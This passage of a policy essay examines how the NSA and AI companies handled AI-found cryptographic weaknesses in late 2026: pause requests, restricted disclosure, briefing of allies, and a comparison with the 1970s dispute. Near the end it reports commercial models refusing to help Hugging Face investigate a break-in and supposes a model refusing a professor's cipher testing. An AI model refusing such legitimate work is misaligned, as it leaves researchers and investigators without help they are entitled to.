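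The NSA may also be tempted to use a flaw while it is being repaired. If the library takes 40 days to fix and the NSA's intelligence staff read the report on the first day, they have more than five weeks to use the flaw against a foreign ministry. The board would have nothing to vote on, because nobody would have decided to withhold the flaw. Companies might suspect that the NSA had slowed the repair, even if it hadn't.

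Officials don't appear to have answered this part of the objection. Their public reply concerns leaks. The NSA did say in 2024 that its Collaboration Center plays no role in offensive operations, but that was long before Gold Eagle. The government could write a rule that only defensive staff may open the reports, and it could have an inspector general check the access records. The NSA would lose some opportunities to spy, but companies would have a better reason to report their unfixed flaws to it.

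AI also weakens the case for keeping flaws at all. *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026), by the head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, calls for changes to the process because many more flaws will soon be found. The timing of the yearly review needs another look. If, without AI, someone else had a 5% chance each month of finding a flaw that the NSA keeps, the chance of it being found within a year would be 46%. If AI raised the monthly chance to 20%, the yearly chance would be 93%. At that rate, a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group would very probably have found the flaw by the time the board reconsidered it, and American users would still have no patch.

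## The December 2026 dispute over AI findings in cryptography

On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged the operators of America's most sensitive networks to replace their encryption faster. One reason it gave was that AI companies had privately told the government about weaknesses in methods now in use. The companies have not published the details. Gold Eagle can report a software flaw to the program's maintainer, but a mathematical method has no maintainer, so it was much less clear whom to tell.

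### Why a cryptographic weakness is harder to share

RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two most common ways of setting up a secure connection, each depend on a mathematical problem that seems too hard to solve in practice. Browsers, banking apps, door cards and software updates rely on the same few problems. If somebody finds a much quicker way to solve one, every product that relies on it becomes weaker at once, even if its programmers made no mistake.

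One new version of the faulty image library would repair all 40 programs that used it, but replacing a cryptographic method means changing both ends of every connection. A hospital's new server can't use a new method with a ten-year-old scanner that supports only the old one, so the hospital leaves the old method switched on until it can update or replace the scanner. Bitcoin, whose signatures depend on elliptic-curve mathematics, is an extreme case because no company can update every owner's wallet.

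A repair also comes too late for data that somebody has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. Suppose a clinic sends records that must stay private for 20 years, and an attack becomes practical in ten. Anything an eavesdropper copied in the past ten years will still be sensitive then, and so will anything copied between now and when the clinic changes its encryption. Changing in two years instead of four would protect two years' worth of records. This is a good reason to warn people long before an attack is practical.

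But the warning also helps attackers. In a hypothetical example, a foreign laboratory could spend $50 million on computing to look for a weakness worth $200 million to it. If it thinks the chance of success is 10%, the search has an expected value of $20 million, less than its cost, so the laboratory doesn't search. If a government then confirms that a weakness exists, and the laboratory raises its estimate to 60%, the expected value rises to $120 million and the search becomes worthwhile. Naming the affected method would raise the estimate further.

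Even a vague warning reveals something about the weakness behind it. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who concluded from the NSA's wording that common elliptic-curve methods were probably the weak ones and that the attack didn't need a quantum computer. He may be wrong, but other governments can draw similar inferences from the same advice.

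### What the companies found

Newspapers have reported much more about the findings than the companies or the government have confirmed.

| Date (2026) | Confirmed in public | Reported from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Anthropic publishes attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a weakened cipher | Companies and officials are discussing AI's progress in code-breaking |
| October | | Anthropic finds a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography and puts such work on hold |
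| November | Anthropic publishes a theoretical attack on newer standards | OpenAI largely reproduces the October finding; Google and OpenAI pause work |
| 2 December | The NSA issues its warning, and eight companies support faster replacement | |
| 3 December | Britain confirms a new discovery | The NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI say they made the discoveries | |
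| 6 December | | The NSA is considering restrictions on research |
| 8 December | The NSA denies slowing technology | |

Anthropic published its summer results in full. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

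The November papers described a theoretical attack on the post-quantum cryptography standards that are supposed to replace RSA and elliptic curves. These standards are designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to keep to their existing timetables, according to *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026).

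Two days later the NSA issued its warning, and many readers connected it with those papers. The companies corrected this misunderstanding on 5 December in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. These weaknesses were unrelated to the November papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST. The companies had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

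The statement doesn't name the affected methods. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026), the New York Times reported that Anthropic found a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. "Reproduced" may suggest that OpenAI knew what to look for, but the companies say they worked separately. The difference matters because if two teams made the discovery independently within weeks of each other, a third team could probably make it too.

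The Financial Times' sources said the research had not broken RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance (bloomingbit, *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, 2026). VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

### Two warnings on the same day

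In a notice of 2 December, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, it said in a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two.

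Both can be true, because a method can become far weaker and still be impractical to break. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best attack on a method takes 2<sup>128</sup> steps, and that an attacker has a million machines that each perform a trillion steps a second. The attack would take about 11 trillion years. If a discovery cuts the work to 2<sup>90</sup> steps, it would take about 39 years. Bank accounts would not be in immediate danger, but a further 40-fold improvement would cut the time to about a year.

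Such an explanation might have prevented some of the alarm. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week, and a US official told Caputo and colleagues that people "don't need to hoard food". The government could have said how far the attack was from being practical without explaining how it worked, though even that would have given rivals some idea of what to expect.

### Whether the companies stopped

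The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to go to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

Reuters then reported that three companies had paused at the NSA's request. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic had been on hold since October and that Google had nearly stopped its research in November. The Information had reported OpenAI's pause on 30 November. VandeHei also describes a request to all three but says it is unclear whether they all complied.

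The official statements don't settle the matter. On 5 December the companies announced no pause and wrote in the present tense about testing their models' cryptographic abilities. On 8 December the NSA said, as quoted by Lotz, that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", but didn't say whether it had asked for a pause. If it meant AI as a whole, it could have said this even after asking for a halt to code-breaking alone.

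The NSA very probably made some request. Three news organisations reported one, and neither the agency nor the companies directly denied it in their statements, although the reporters may have relied on some of the same people. How much work stopped is much less certain. Anthropic published its papers on the newer standards in the middle of its reported pause, so either it had finished that work earlier or the pause covered only part of its research.

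### Who else knew

In their statement, the companies say they told the US government and mention no one else. VandeHei says more specifically that they told the NSA and CAISI. CAISI is part of NIST, the American standards body, so NIST had at least one way to hear the news.

Some other companies also knew something. On 2 December, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a statement supporting the government's advice (Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026). Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that day, "Yes, we were briefed on something." He didn't say who briefed the company or how much it was told. Briefing Cloudflare makes sense because it carries traffic for many websites and can change the encryption for many of them at once.

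Britain is the only ally that has publicly confirmed hearing about the discovery before the press did. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", but wouldn't name the affected methods. Questions about who had found it, he said, were "for NSA". He didn't say when the agency was told, so it is unclear whether Britain had weeks or only hours to prepare. The NCSC publicly backed the American advisory on the day it appeared.

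The British account doesn't reveal whether Canada, Australia, New Zealand or any EU country received the same message. The companies don't say whether they told foreign standards bodies or academic cryptographers. Valsorda had to work from the NSA's published wording, which suggests that at least some respected specialists outside the companies knew no more than the public. A foreign standards body might have to decide this winter whether to keep recommending a method that American officials know to be weak.

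Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and to finish critical systems sooner. But Britain's NCSC has kept its timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Whitehouse insisted that the dates "aren't optional" and said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. The agency may consider the danger more distant than the companies do, or it may doubt that hospitals and power stations can move as fast as an AI company. British hospitals can't tell which, because the evidence is classified.

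### The case for restricted circulation

Anthropic and OpenAI have limited who can see the findings and won't publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

There is a good argument for keeping the methods secret for now. The maintainer of the image library needs to know which line of code is wrong, but a hospital can follow its instructions to move to NIST's newer standards without knowing how an attack on elliptic curves works. Publishing the method would therefore greatly help attackers but do little for most defenders. Some intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the work, according to VandeHei.

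The main drawback of keeping the code and the proof secret is that outsiders can't check the claim. In July, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explained how they normally would. When an attack runs in a few hours, as the one on HAWK does against a weaker version of the scheme, the finder can share the code for anyone to run. An attack that only makes code-breaking somewhat faster is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but experts still have to read the theorem to confirm that it matches the finder's claim.

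Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic's cryptography statement says, and doesn't* (2026) went through the companies' statement sentence by sentence and found almost no detail about the weaknesses. Without the discovery dates, readers can't judge whether the companies reported the weaknesses promptly. The companies could publish a digital fingerprint of their original report, a short code that reveals nothing now but would later prove that they hadn't altered the text. They might also be able to use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing why.

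### The case against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work in cryptography and helped invent zero-knowledge proofs, set out a different position in Fortune on 4 December. She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her article in their statement while withholding their methods. The two are compatible, since a company can keep one result secret and go on looking for others.

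Other cryptographers had already made related arguments. Matt Blaze, who is no admirer of AI companies, defended Anthropic's published work on 30 November, writing, "We can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers" (Blaze, 2026). He thinks cryptography improves because people make inconvenient discoveries. In July, Green had called this an ideal time for AI to become good at code-breaking (quoted in Willison, 2026). The world is choosing new methods, so a weakness found now does much less harm than one found after everybody has switched.

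Green's point is the best argument against a broad pause. The NSA is telling organisations to move quickly to the newer standards. If AI companies stop testing those standards, organisations may spend years moving to methods that have been scrutinised less than they could have been. A pause on the older methods alone would avoid this problem. Those methods are being phased out, and further progress against them would mostly give thieves more to steal.

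Even a narrow pause only helps if the companies are well ahead of everyone else. A pause could prevent real harm if the nearest foreign rival is 18 months behind and the most important systems can move in 12, but if the rival is three months behind, it delays only the Americans. Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly about a month apart, which suggests a short lead, but both have exceptional models and computing power, so that gap isn't a good guide to anyone else's progress.

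Whatever the companies do, organisations can make the next discovery less disruptive by building systems that let them change cryptographic methods without replacing the equipment. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats this "crypto-agility" as the real measure of readiness, and NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends it as part of the move to newer standards. If replacing a method took weeks instead of years, an ordinary embargo might be long enough.

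### Requests that work like rules

VandeHei says the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models is "like a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He doesn't object to the result, and calls the cooperation over encryption "smart, proactive thinking". But Conner's complaint about the release of GPT-5.6 also applies here, because a company may not dare to refuse a private request.

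Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the NSA was considering going further and imposing sweeping restrictions, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) lists three. People doing sensitive cryptography work with AI would need US security clearances, commercial users would be less able to look for weaknesses in algorithms, and the NSA would see any significant finding first. Reuters' sources said the agency had already shown the proposals to AI companies.

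Requiring clearances would exclude most foreign researchers, and limits on commercial models would affect academics everywhere. A model might refuse to help a professor in Leuven test a student's new cipher, just as commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in. The companies' new safeguards could cause such refusals even if the NSA never adopts a rule.

Giving the NSA a first look at findings is the most delicate proposal, because the agency breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. A weakness in a method used worldwide is far more useful to it than a flaw in one program. It is unclear whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which agencies decide whether to disclose flaws, would cover a mathematical discovery. The NSA's conduct in this case is reassuring up to a point, because it publicly told people to abandon the affected methods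 even though its own code-breakers will eventually lose some access as a result. But it could still read old messages in the meantime, and a first look at a future finding would give it the chance to keep that finding secret.

*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) states the practical objection in its headline: "No way to maintain a monopoly over math." That is probably right over a period of years, but it is a weaker objection to a delay of a few months while banks and governments change their systems.

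### The dispute of the late 1970s

The NSA and academic cryptographers had a similar argument almost 50 years earlier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met communicate secretly. Three researchers at MIT devised RSA the following year. In July 1977 NSA employee Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, an engineers' association, warning that papers at its upcoming conference might break arms export rules. Meyer wrote as a private citizen, and the NSA said it had not asked him to.

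The letter had no legal force, but it made universities cautious for a while. MIT held back copies of the RSA paper while its lawyers considered the risk. Stanford's lawyers advised Hellman to present his students' papers himself, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. Nobody was prosecuted. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that it was unconstitutional to use the arms rules to stop private researchers from publishing cryptographic ideas.

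The episode of Meyer's letter supports the complaint about informal requests. One letter of doubtful authority made two leading universities hesitate, and the researchers had no ruling to challenge. The episode also supports Goldwasser's argument, because the work the letter threatened became the basis of secure commerce on the internet.

Another part of the same dispute favours the NSA. Diffie and Hellman also criticised the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that IBM had designed with the agency's help. They thought its keys were too short, and some critics suspected that the unexplained parts of the design hid a back door. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, revealed that those parts protected the cipher against a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, which IBM had known about since 1974. IBM had kept quiet after talking to the NSA, because explaining the design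 would have revealed the attack.

The secret lasted until about 1990, when the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the same technique. Restricted circulation gave the United States an advantage of about 16 years, during which users of the American cipher were safe from the attack. But Japanese designers had not been told about the technique, and FEAL, a cipher they published in 1987, turned out to be very weak against it. The foreign standards bodies of 2026 could make a similar mistake if nobody briefs them.

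The NSA can't count on another 16 years of secrecy. Few people outside intelligence agencies studied code-breaking in 1974, but at least two companies used AI to find the 2026 weaknesses. There is also no hidden protection this time, because the affected methods are already in use and people have to replace them. However, a temporary delay in publication harms the public less than it would have in 1977, because academics then mostly wanted to publish new ways of protecting messages, while Anthropic and OpenAI are holding back ways of attacking them.

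The earlier dispute ended in a compromise. In 1981 a study group that included academics and an NSA representative recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. Some did, and the NSA seldom asked for changes. One member, George Davida, whose invention the government had briefly placed under a secrecy order, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would restrain research. But the arrangement was public, so researchers knew what the agency was asking and that they could refuse.

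A written procedure of that kind would be better than today's private requests. It could allow delays in publishing attacks on cryptographic methods still in use, with a date for reviewing each delay, and leave companies free to test the newer standards. It should also specify when to tell allied agencies and foreign standards bodies about a weakness, since their citizens use the same mathematics.
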